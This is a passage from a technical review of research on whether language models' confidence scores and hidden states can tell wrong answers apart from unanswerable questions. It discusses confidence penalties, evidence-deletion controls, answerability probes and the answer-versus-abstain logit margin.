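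Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. The researchers tested larger groups of responses, training on each question at several thresholds, and a penalty that depends on the threshold in the prompt. Each change helped on average, but the direction of each effect varied between the three training runs, and each margin of error included zero. With the threshold-dependent penalty, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, about the same as with a fixed penalty.

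The work on RLEC suggests why Terven and colleagues' model failed to distinguish thresholds. They had already stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but their reward is the one RLEC reaches only at the end of training, when *b* is 1. When He and colleagues kept *b* at 1 throughout, their model also failed to distinguish thresholds. Under that reward, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one at any threshold, so if every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the mean removes the threshold. The two studies used different models and data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

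Grading by exact matching causes a further problem for any reward based on accuracy. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand, with help from a chatbot, and found 40 that were correct in meaning but had been marked wrong. They had chosen the sample to cover particular kinds of cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting these labels left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged. But a model trained on such labels learns to estimate the chance of matching the reference string, which can be lower than the chance of being right. For example, the reference answer for Jacques Sernas was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would mark "French" as wrong.

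## Does low confidence show that a model uses the evidence?

Several of these training methods make models less confident, or more likely to abstain, when evidence is missing. Supporters of the confidence penalty take this as a sign that the model has stopped relying on shortcuts. But a model could also lower its confidence because of some other difference between texts with and without evidence.

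Lee and colleagues base their claim on about 7,000 HotpotQA questions that their models had not trained on. Each question came with an evidence-positive text, made of the sentences people had marked as evidence, and an evidence-negative text, a single sentence containing the answer. They recorded each model's span probability for the correct answer.

### Reading the confidence curves

Each curve plots one model's confidences on one kind of text, sorted from lowest to highest. The area under a curve, divided by the number of texts, is the mean confidence. Ideally the area is large for evidence-positive texts and small for evidence-negative ones.

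The model with the plain penalty has a smaller area for evidence-negative texts than a baseline trained on single paragraphs, and about the same area for evidence-positive texts. With the biased predictor, the evidence-negative area shrinks and the evidence-positive area grows. The paper gives no figures for the areas. It also has no curve for a model trained on the same texts without a penalty, so some of the change may come from the texts alone.

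The curves show only the probability of the correct answer, which also falls if the model becomes confident in a different span, such as "1945". Sorting also separates each question's two texts, so the curves can't show how often a model was more confident in the version with the evidence.

A wider gap between the mean confidences doesn't necessarily make the two kinds of text easier to tell apart. Suppose a model gives these confidences to five texts of each kind, before and after training with a penalty:

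| | Evidence present | Mean | Evidence missing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.59 |
| After | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.62, 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.64, 0.34, 0.32, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.28 |

The gap between the means grows from 0.17 to 0.48, but the ten texts stay in the same order. A text with evidence outranks one without it in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84 both before and after. In either case, a user who wants to accept four of the five supported answers also has to accept one unsupported answer. One could calculate the AUROC from the complete curves, but Lee and colleagues compare only the areas.

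### New questions, familiar texts

Lee and colleagues present the curves as evidence that their model avoids shortcuts on unseen data. The questions are new, but the evidence-negative texts are single answer sentences, one of the three kinds used in training. The evidence-positive texts average 2.38 sentences and normally draw on two HotpotQA paragraphs, so counting sentences would separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly.

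A model could therefore produce good curves by lowering its confidence whenever the input is a single sentence. Training also included longer evidence-negative texts, which makes this less likely, and the model's low F1 on whole single paragraphs suggests that it learned more than this rule. But the curves don't include the longer evidence-negative texts, so they can't rule out this explanation.

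Three controls would make the test more convincing:

- **Matched length.** The text "Korea got independence in 1945. World War II ended in 1945" could be compared with "Korea got independence in 1945. World War II began in 1939", which has the same number of words.
- **A new kind of missing evidence.** All the evidence-negative texts in training keep the answer sentence whole. A new test could remove the year from that sentence and keep the date of the war's end.
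- **Another dataset.** This would show whether the model relies on something peculiar to HotpotQA.

### Deleting a sentence of the same length

Deleting a passage also shortens the text and moves later words, as *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns, so lost support may not explain all of the change in confidence. Researchers can control for this by deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length from another copy of the text. The effect of the evidence is then

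$$c(\text{irrelevant sentence deleted}) - c(\text{evidence deleted}),$$

where *c* is the model's confidence in its original answer. Suppose confidence in "Korea" falls from 0.94 to 0.40 without the sentence about the end of the war, and to 0.45 without an equally long sentence about Korean exports. Losing the evidence then accounts for only 0.05 of the fall.

Lei and Liu (2026) used this control in *SELD* to study context compression, in which a program shortens a text before a model reads it. They took questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset. For each question, they deleted either a sentence marked as evidence or an unmarked sentence of exactly the same token length from the same paragraph. They tested four language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, without extra training.

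In the development data, the answer stayed the same after each deletion in 63% to 78% of pairs. The main test used only new pairs with unchanged answers and compared how much each deletion lowered the token probability of the original answer. Deleting the evidence lowered it more in only 53.9% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lei and Liu acknowledge that including only unchanged answers puts a measure based on the answer at a disadvantage. Their figures imply a rate of about 63% over all pairs, which is still a weak signal.

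The probabilities of other possible answers were more informative. The SELD score uses the log-probability that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer. If $\ell_O$ lists these values for the original text and $\ell_X$ for the shortened one, then

$$\text{SELD} = 1 - \rho(\ell_O, \ell_X),$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. The score ignores a change that only makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. It was higher for the evidence deletion in 82.7% of the pairs with unchanged answers. "Korea" can thus remain the top answer, with much the same probability, while the model's preferences among the other answers shift. Steady confidence in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence.

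Matching length doesn't isolate the loss of support. A separate ranking model, which saw only the question and the deleted sentences, identified the evidence deletion in 75.7% of the same pairs. Evidence sentences presumably sound more relevant to the question than the control sentences do. SELD may therefore succeed partly by detecting the loss of a relevant-sounding sentence, whether or not the answer needed it.

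Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 of these pairs, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity that links the facts. The models could answer correctly without any text in only 87 of those 751.

The 2WikiMultihopQA pairs would test Lee and colleagues' models on examples that are matched in length and come from a new dataset. The HotpotQA pairs would be less suitable because they come from the models' training set.

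*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used the same kind of control and found that evidence had a large effect. It ran each version of 64 prompts three times. Most runs gave exactly the right answer for 63 of the 64 intact prompts, but for only 9 without the key passage. When the researchers instead removed a passage of similar length that didn't contain the answer, most runs were exactly right for 57 of 59 prompts. They had picked prompts on which earlier runs succeeded with the key passage and failed without it, so the result shows that the effect is repeatable but not how common it is.

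### Confidence that moves to another answer

A model can lose confidence in one answer and become just as confident in another. *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2023) reports this in a RoBERTa-based model trained only on ordinary questions from two multiple-choice datasets, HellaSwag and Social IQA. HellaSwag questions are about what happens next in a scene and have four options, while Social IQA questions are about social situations and have three.

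The researchers replaced the correct option with one from another question, so that every option was wrong. On HellaSwag, the model's mean confidence was 0.78 in the correct option and 0.20 in its replacement. The model had mostly moved its confidence to one of the other wrong options, so its confidence remained almost as uneven across the four options as before. A measure of this spread fell only from 0.36 to 0.31, whereas it would be near zero for a model with no preference among wrong options.

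In another test, they deleted everything except the options, including the question. The model still picked the formerly correct option 66% of the time on HellaSwag (chance is 25%) and 46% of the time on Social IQA (chance is 33%). When they replaced the scene or question with one from another item, it picked that option 61% of the time on HellaSwag and 40% on Social IQA. Nothing outside the options gave a reason to prefer that one, so the model must have used cues in the options themselves.

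A threshold on the model's highest confidence was also poor at distinguishing altered questions from ordinary ones, with an accuracy of 55% to 70%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated the tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chatbot model that could decline to answer, using 200 questions from each dataset. It declined 54% of the HellaSwag items that had only options, but an average of 9.6% in the other five tests.

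Fine-tuning can also make a model more confident when it has nothing relevant to read. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) examines a model that reads a document and chooses among fixed options. When the evidence was removed, mean confidence was 0.57 for the original model and 0.67 and 0.83 for two fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions were about as confident as they were on documents with evidence. On a sentiment question with three options, the original model gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents without evidence.

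### Deleting evidence from a search agent's library

When a model can abstain, researchers can test what it does without having to interpret a probability. In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested search agents on multi-hop questions with a library of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They hid the passage that states the answer, then searched for other passages that revealed it and hid those too. They repeated this for up to four rounds and discarded any question whose answer they could still find.

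In an initial audit, every model abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact. The audit did not include agents trained with the paper's own method. A high abstention rate is therefore a weak sign that an agent has noticed missing evidence. When its prompt allowed abstention, Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, abstained on 36.6% of questions with the evidence deleted and 30.2% with it intact. The rates were 84.4% and 76% for a system in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved passages.

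This comparison probably understates how much agents respond to the evidence they read. An agent can respond to intact evidence only if its searches find it, and an agent that finds nothing has good reason to abstain even if the library contains the answer. Before any search training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions with intact evidence.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a false answer to the library and looked at questions the agents had previously answered correctly. When agents still retrieved the true source, they switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% when they missed it. Reading the source seems to matter, although the agents may have found it more often on easier questions.

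Rewarding only correct answers reduces abstention in search agents, as it did in Song and colleagues' mathematics experiments. In three training runs that rewarded only exact matches, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend partly on whether the agent retrieved the source. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 with the source and 0.25 without it, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.1. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence has been deleted. If *g* is the reward for a right answer and *p* the chance of being right on an answerable question, answering pays when

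$$pg - 0.1(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{0.1}{g+0.1}.$$

The threshold is about 9% with the source and 29% without it. The Brier reward makes no such distinction.

The trained Qwen2.5-7B agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with intact evidence. That 9.8-point difference is no larger than the differences for some of the other models. The trained Llama-3.1-8B agent had a much larger difference of 27.5 points (52.5% and 25.0%), but that result comes from a single training run. Both agents had trained on this kind of deletion, so these results don't show how they would handle other kinds of missing evidence.

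The lower reward for answers without the source doesn't seem to explain the abstentions. When the researchers raised it from 0.25 to 1, abstention on deleted-evidence questions stayed at 39.6% in a run with the same random seed. Removing the penalty for wrong answers reduced abstention to 20.6%.

### Harmless edits and lost support

A model that abstains whenever a text changes would do well on a test that deletes evidence, even if it never checked the evidence. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, therefore also test edits that shouldn't affect the answer. One example question is where the founder of Cedar Museum was born. One passage names the founder as Mara Lin, and another gives Lin's birthplace as Bellhaven. If the second passage is missing, the model should say that the text doesn't give the birthplace. If someone only rewords that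 passage, the model should still answer "Bellhaven".

They used six kinds of edit, with 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each, and none of the edits appeared in training. The baseline in the table learned from a reward for the final result, which required both the right answer and the complete evidence. The new method also replays some episodes with a different step to estimate how much each step, such as a search, contributed. The figures are percentages of correct responses, averaged over eight training runs.

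| Edit | Correct response | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Keep the answer | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Irrelevant text added | Keep the answer | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Evidence deleted | Report the gap or find other support | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Relation changed | Follow the new text | 58.8 | 69.4 |
| Scope changed | Follow the new text | 50.6 | 62.3 |
| Value changed | Follow the new text | 61.0 | 71.0 |

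A relation edit might change "founded" to "funded", and a scope edit might change "none of the six sensors" to "not all of the six sensors". A model that never changed its answer could do well on the first two rows but would fail the others, while one that always abstained would fail the first two rows even though it could pass the deletion test. Replacing "founded" with "funded" barely changes the length of the text, so sensitivity to short inputs can't explain success on edits like this.

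The new method did better on every kind of edit, but it still failed a quarter of the deletion tests. It also made scope errors. When a text stated that not all of the sensors had passed, the model answered that some had, although possibly none had. Meng and colleagues score only the responses, so their results don't show whether the models became less confident when they kept an unsupported answer.

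A confidence gap can show that a model responds differently to two collections of texts. That may be enough for a developer whose unanswerable inputs will always resemble those in the test, provided the confidence scores also reliably rank answerable inputs above unanswerable ones. To show that the missing evidence causes the difference, researchers have to remove or change the evidence and compare the result with that of an equally large edit that leaves the evidence intact. The curves of Lee and colleagues lack that comparison. Researchers could run a simplified version of Meng and colleagues' tests on Lee and colleagues' models, supplying the passages and recording the probabilities of all the candidate answers so that a confident switch to another wrong answer would not count as doubt.

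## Can one confidence score serve for both wrong answers and unanswerable questions?

Training with a confidence penalty makes a low confidence score ambiguous. In an ordinary model, a low score suggests that the answer may be wrong. After training with the penalty, it could also mean that the passage doesn't support any answer. The difference matters to the user, because a better model might correct a wrong answer, but only another document can supply information missing from the passage.

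### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner tested whether confidence separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions in five existing models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable, which gives three groups: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so wrong answers outnumber right ones.

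Wagner compared two sources of information about each question. Output confidence consists of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. Wagner trained simple linear classifiers on each source, some to predict whether the answer was right and others to predict whether the question was answerable. These are their AUROCs:

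| Source and prediction | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, right answer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerable question | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, right answer | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable question | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but it predicted poorly whether the question had an answer. The hidden state predicted answerability very well in every model, and in the larger models it also predicted well whether an answer was right.

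The group averages show why output confidence does badly. For Gemma, measured in standard deviations from the overall mean, they are:

| Group | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable questions | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Wrong answers and unanswerable questions get almost the same confidence score, so confidence alone barely separates them. On a graph with confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical axis, right answers are at the top right, wrong answers at the top left and unanswerable questions at the bottom left. The pattern is much the same for the other four models.

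The low AUROCs for answerability partly reflect how often the models were wrong. Suppose a right answer gets higher confidence than an unanswerable question 80% of the time, but a wrong answer does so only 50% of the time. If the model gets 42% of answerable questions right, the AUROC for answerability is 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.5, or about 0.63. At 90% accuracy it would be 0.77, though the model would be no better at recognising unanswerable questions. Output confidence may therefore look more useful in stronger models than it did in these five. The overlap in confidence between wrong answers and unanswerable questions is the more basic finding, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

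The pattern in the answerability scores could also have come from training, since the classifier's training labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. To check this, Wagner trained a new classifier on data with no wrong answers. It still placed wrong answers 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the right-answer average.

### Signal or wording?

A high AUROC on SelfAware doesn't require much understanding. A classifier that uses only word counts reaches 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary. Asking a model whether it can answer correctly also works on some models. The AUROC is 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. A model's output can therefore carry information about answerability, even though the ordinary probability of its answer carries little.

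*CREPE* is a fairer test because its questions with and without false premises come from the same internet forum. Word counts score only 0.59. The trained hidden-state classifiers fall to between 0.69 and 0.73, and a simpler method based on the difference between each group's average hidden state scores 0.74 to 0.78. Output confidence is close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58, and asking the models directly whether the premise is false scores 0.67 at best. Hidden states still outperform the other methods, but much of their near-perfect score on SelfAware seems to come from differences in wording.

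Neither dataset includes a passage, so neither tests the kind of missing evidence in the Korea example. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) uses two datasets that do include passages, SQuAD 2.0 and the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue. In its version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by a similar paragraph that lacks the needed fact. Classifiers based on word counts do no better than chance (0.48), but those based on hidden states do far better in all six models tested. Hidden-state classifiers trained on either dataset also work on the other, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. These results are better evidence that models represent missing support than the SelfAware result is.

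The idea that a model's hidden states can indicate whether a question is answerable goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which found this in models that usually answered unanswerable questions anyway. The study gave three models questions with passages from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. With an ordinary prompt, the models' F1 for identifying unanswerable questions was between 6 and 46. Linear classifiers trained on 800 hidden states from the same models scored between 76 and 90.

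Adding an instruction on what to do if a question was unanswerable raised the models' own F1 to between 54 and 92, but it hardly changed most of the classifiers' scores. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models use information they already had. It also lowered F1 on answerable questions by about 8 points on average.

A classifier can find information in a model's hidden state that the model never uses. To test whether one model used information about answerability, Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of its hidden state from which a linear classifier could predict answerability. The model's F1 for identifying unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so it had been using at least some of that information.

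Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted a model's average hidden state on answerable inputs from its average on unanswerable ones. The result is a direction that can be added to the hidden state on any new input. Adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them answer even when the passage was insufficient. The direction also worked on other datasets, although the best cut-off between answerable and unanswerable varied.

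### Two thresholds

Wagner's remedy shows an answer only if both its confidence and its answerability score are high enough. The two kinds of error have separate limits. The system may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and show at most 50% of the wrong answers the model produces.

The method uses one part of the data to set the thresholds, a second to check the limits, and a third to measure coverage, which here means the share of the model's right answers that the system shows. The check allows for small samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the system answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-p)^{41}$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.07. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 7%, below the limit of 15%.

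On this model, the two thresholds met both limits and showed 75% of the right answers. A single threshold on output confidence also met both limits but showed only 31%. Unanswerable questions often get fairly high confidence, so a single threshold strict enough to keep them out also hides many right answers.

The comparison rests on only 16 right answers, of which two thresholds showed 12 and one threshold showed 5. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, two thresholds had average coverage of 59% and passed the check on 68 splits. The 8-billion-parameter model is also a favourable case for two thresholds. In the main test, they met both limits on only two of the five models, while a single confidence threshold met them on three, though with coverage of only 12% to 31%. Wagner describes two thresholds as the only policy to pass at 14 billion parameters, but in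 the detailed results a threshold on answerability alone also passed, with coverage of 35% compared with 47% for two thresholds.

A single score that combined both signals did slightly better than the two thresholds. Wagner trained a classifier to merge confidence and answerability into one number, and on the 8-billion-parameter model it showed 13 of the 16 right answers. One number may therefore be enough for a developer who only has to decide which answers to show, as with the learned selectors described earlier. But the developer can't tell from a low combined score whether the answer is probably wrong or the question has no answer.

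### Answering against abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* uses a score that compares a model's inclination to answer with its inclination to abstain. Before the model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a raw score, or logit. The researchers collected 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and counted all others as beginning an answer. The margin is

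$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}},$$

where each *z* is the highest logit in its group. A margin of zero or more counts as answering. On one question without a known answer, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made its best answering token about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

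The study covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable inputs. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer yet, such as unsolved scientific problems, and the other two are SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The mean AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable inputs was 0.811. The averages for each dataset, calculated from the paper's results for individual models, are:

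| Dataset | AUROC | Unanswerable inputs on the answering side | Answerable inputs on the abstaining side |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

Unanswerable inputs had lower margins than answerable ones on every dataset, but the two distributions overlapped. For every model, some unanswerable inputs still had margins above zero (27% on average, as mentioned at the start).

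Zero is also a poor cut-off on some datasets. On MuSiQue, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on 74% of the answerable ones. A lower cut-off would let the model answer many of the answerable questions it declined, but on SQuAD 2.0 it would make the models answer even more of the questions they should decline.

### Early commitment, late correction

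Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits, so the margin can be split into direct contributions from each part. The parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and larger blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. A contribution is positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining.

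For the first 80% of the network's layers, contributions favoured answering on average, even on unanswerable inputs where the model eventually abstained. On those inputs, the total then fell sharply. On unanswerable inputs that the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising through about 90% of the layers, then fell too little to bring the margin below zero. The researchers conclude that the earlier layers of these models build up a commitment to answering, which the later layers correct too weakly.

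To find the responsible parts, they gave each head and MLP in a selected set a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable inputs and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every gate towards 1, and in another towards 0. They call a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed on despite the push towards 0, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed off despite the push towards 1. These parts made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each network, and the commitment-promoting ones tended to come earlier in the network.

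The names are sometimes misleading. A gate stays on if its part contributes more to the margin on answerable inputs than on unanswerable ones. Suppose a part adds nothing on answerable inputs and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards abstention only when it should, but it is labelled commitment-promoting under this rule.

This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite of the expected effect, switching 31.7% of all inputs from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Amplifying the parts worked more as expected. At up to three times normal strength, the commitment-promoting parts made models answer more and the abstention-promoting parts made them abstain more. But even at 1,000 times normal strength, the abstention-promoting parts left most of the wrong commitments in place.

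The running total is better evidence of early commitment because it doesn't depend on these labels. However, it counts only direct contributions to the margin. If an early head detects that a date is missing and a later MLP uses that information to change the margin, the total attributes the whole change to the MLP.

The selected parts contain useful information that the final margin loses. When the researchers trained a small classifier on these parts' separate contributions, the AUROC on held-out inputs rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The classifier abstained on 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the zero cut-off. Adjusting the threshold may account for some of the fewer abstentions, but it can't explain the higher AUROC.

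### Why the two studies differ

Wagner's output classifiers barely detect unanswerable questions, while the margin detects them fairly well, yet both scores come from the model's output. One reason is that they measure different things. Suppose a model has just read the Korea passage and can begin its response with one of three tokens:

| | "Korea" | "Ghana" | "Unknown" | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
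| Unsure which country | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 4.09 |
| Unsure whether to answer | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The probability of "Korea" and the entropy are the same in both rows, but the margin is very different. Wagner's measures can't distinguish these rows because they don't depend on which tokens are competing with the answer.

The prompt matters too. Wagner prompts for an answer in a few words without mentioning abstention, so abstaining tokens may get too little probability to be informative. Slobodkin and colleagues found that adding a sentence about unanswerable questions to the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains.

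The datasets also differ, but easier wording in one of them can't explain the contrast. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, word counts reached 0.94 on both SelfAware, where output confidence did badly, and KUQ, where the margin did fairly well. No experiment has compared Wagner's confidence scores with the margin on the same questions and prompt, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

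The margin study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. The margin might be low for those as well, especially if models abstain on questions they are likely to get wrong. It would then have the same problem as ordinary confidence.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models abstain when their confidence is low. They gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

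In the second round, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, corrected for its general overconfidence, was 77%.

To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, researchers changed the hidden state of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They took the average hidden state on questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, subtracted the average on questions where the two were closer, and used the difference as a direction for confidence. Pushing the state towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between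 abstaining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

In the experiment, changing this internal state changed how often the model abstained, but the state isn't purely confidence in an answer. Its direction came from the gap between answering and abstaining, which closely resembles the margin in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. The 67% figure is also less informative than it looks, because the model picks the most probable option, so shifting probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as abstaining less.

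All the questions had a correct option, although the prompt warned that some might not. The study therefore shows how models decide whether to risk a wrong answer, but it doesn't show how they respond to missing evidence. Its results are compatible with Wagner's, because a model can use confidence to avoid likely errors and still fail to recognize many unanswerable questions.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of abstention in all four models. So even for answerable questions, the decision to abstain depends on more than the probability of the answer.

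### Where training should act

A confidence penalty acts on the answer distribution. It could work even though output confidence is a poor guide to answerability before training, because the hidden state often contains information about whether a question is answerable, and the penalty would reward the model for using it. But the penalty can't favour abstention over another answer. In the example above, both rows have the same entropy, so the penalty is the same for both. If it succeeded completely on the first token, "Korea", "Ghana" and "Unknown" would be equally probable and the margin would be zero, which still counts as answering.

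Developers could instead train a separate answerability score without changing the model's answers. This separates doubt about an answer from doubt about whether the question can be answered, but the threshold for abstaining may not suit new kinds of question. Kamiński and colleagues used a hidden-state classifier to decide when models should abstain, and tested it on kinds of question it had not been trained on. For two of the models, it abstained on 94% to 99% of mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although half of each set was unanswerable. Across four models, the classifier raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain raised it by 5 to 9 points more.

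Training could also strengthen the link between an existing answerability signal and the decision to abstain. This looks like the most promising target for questions with a passage, because the signal is often strong and an instruction alone can make models act on it. Judge-Then-Solve trains this link by making the model abstain after it writes "unanswerable". The loss used to find the commitment-promoting parts could also train it if used to update the model's weights, because it lowers the margin on unanswerable inputs and raises it on answerable ones. The loss would need a limit, since the margin can grow without bound in either direction.

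A stronger link helps less when the signal is weak, as it is for false premises. Wagner instructed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to point out false assumptions in *CREPE* questions. It challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When a hidden-state classifier selected which questions got the instruction, the model challenged only 14% of the sound premises, but it also challenged only 42% of the false ones. The share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. Better results would probably require training the model to recognise false premises.

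None of these studies trained its models with a confidence penalty, so nobody knows how the penalty would affect the L-shaped pattern. Lee and colleagues' confidence curves can't answer this because they don't separate wrong answers from right ones. A direct test would measure confidence in Wagner's three groups before and after penalty training, using questions with passages.

One score could serve both purposes if the penalty lowered confidence on unanswerable questions well below confidence on wrong answers and left confidence on right answers unchanged. Two cut-offs would then separate the three groups. If confidence on wrong answers fell too, developers would still need a separate answerability score to distinguish them from unanswerable questions.
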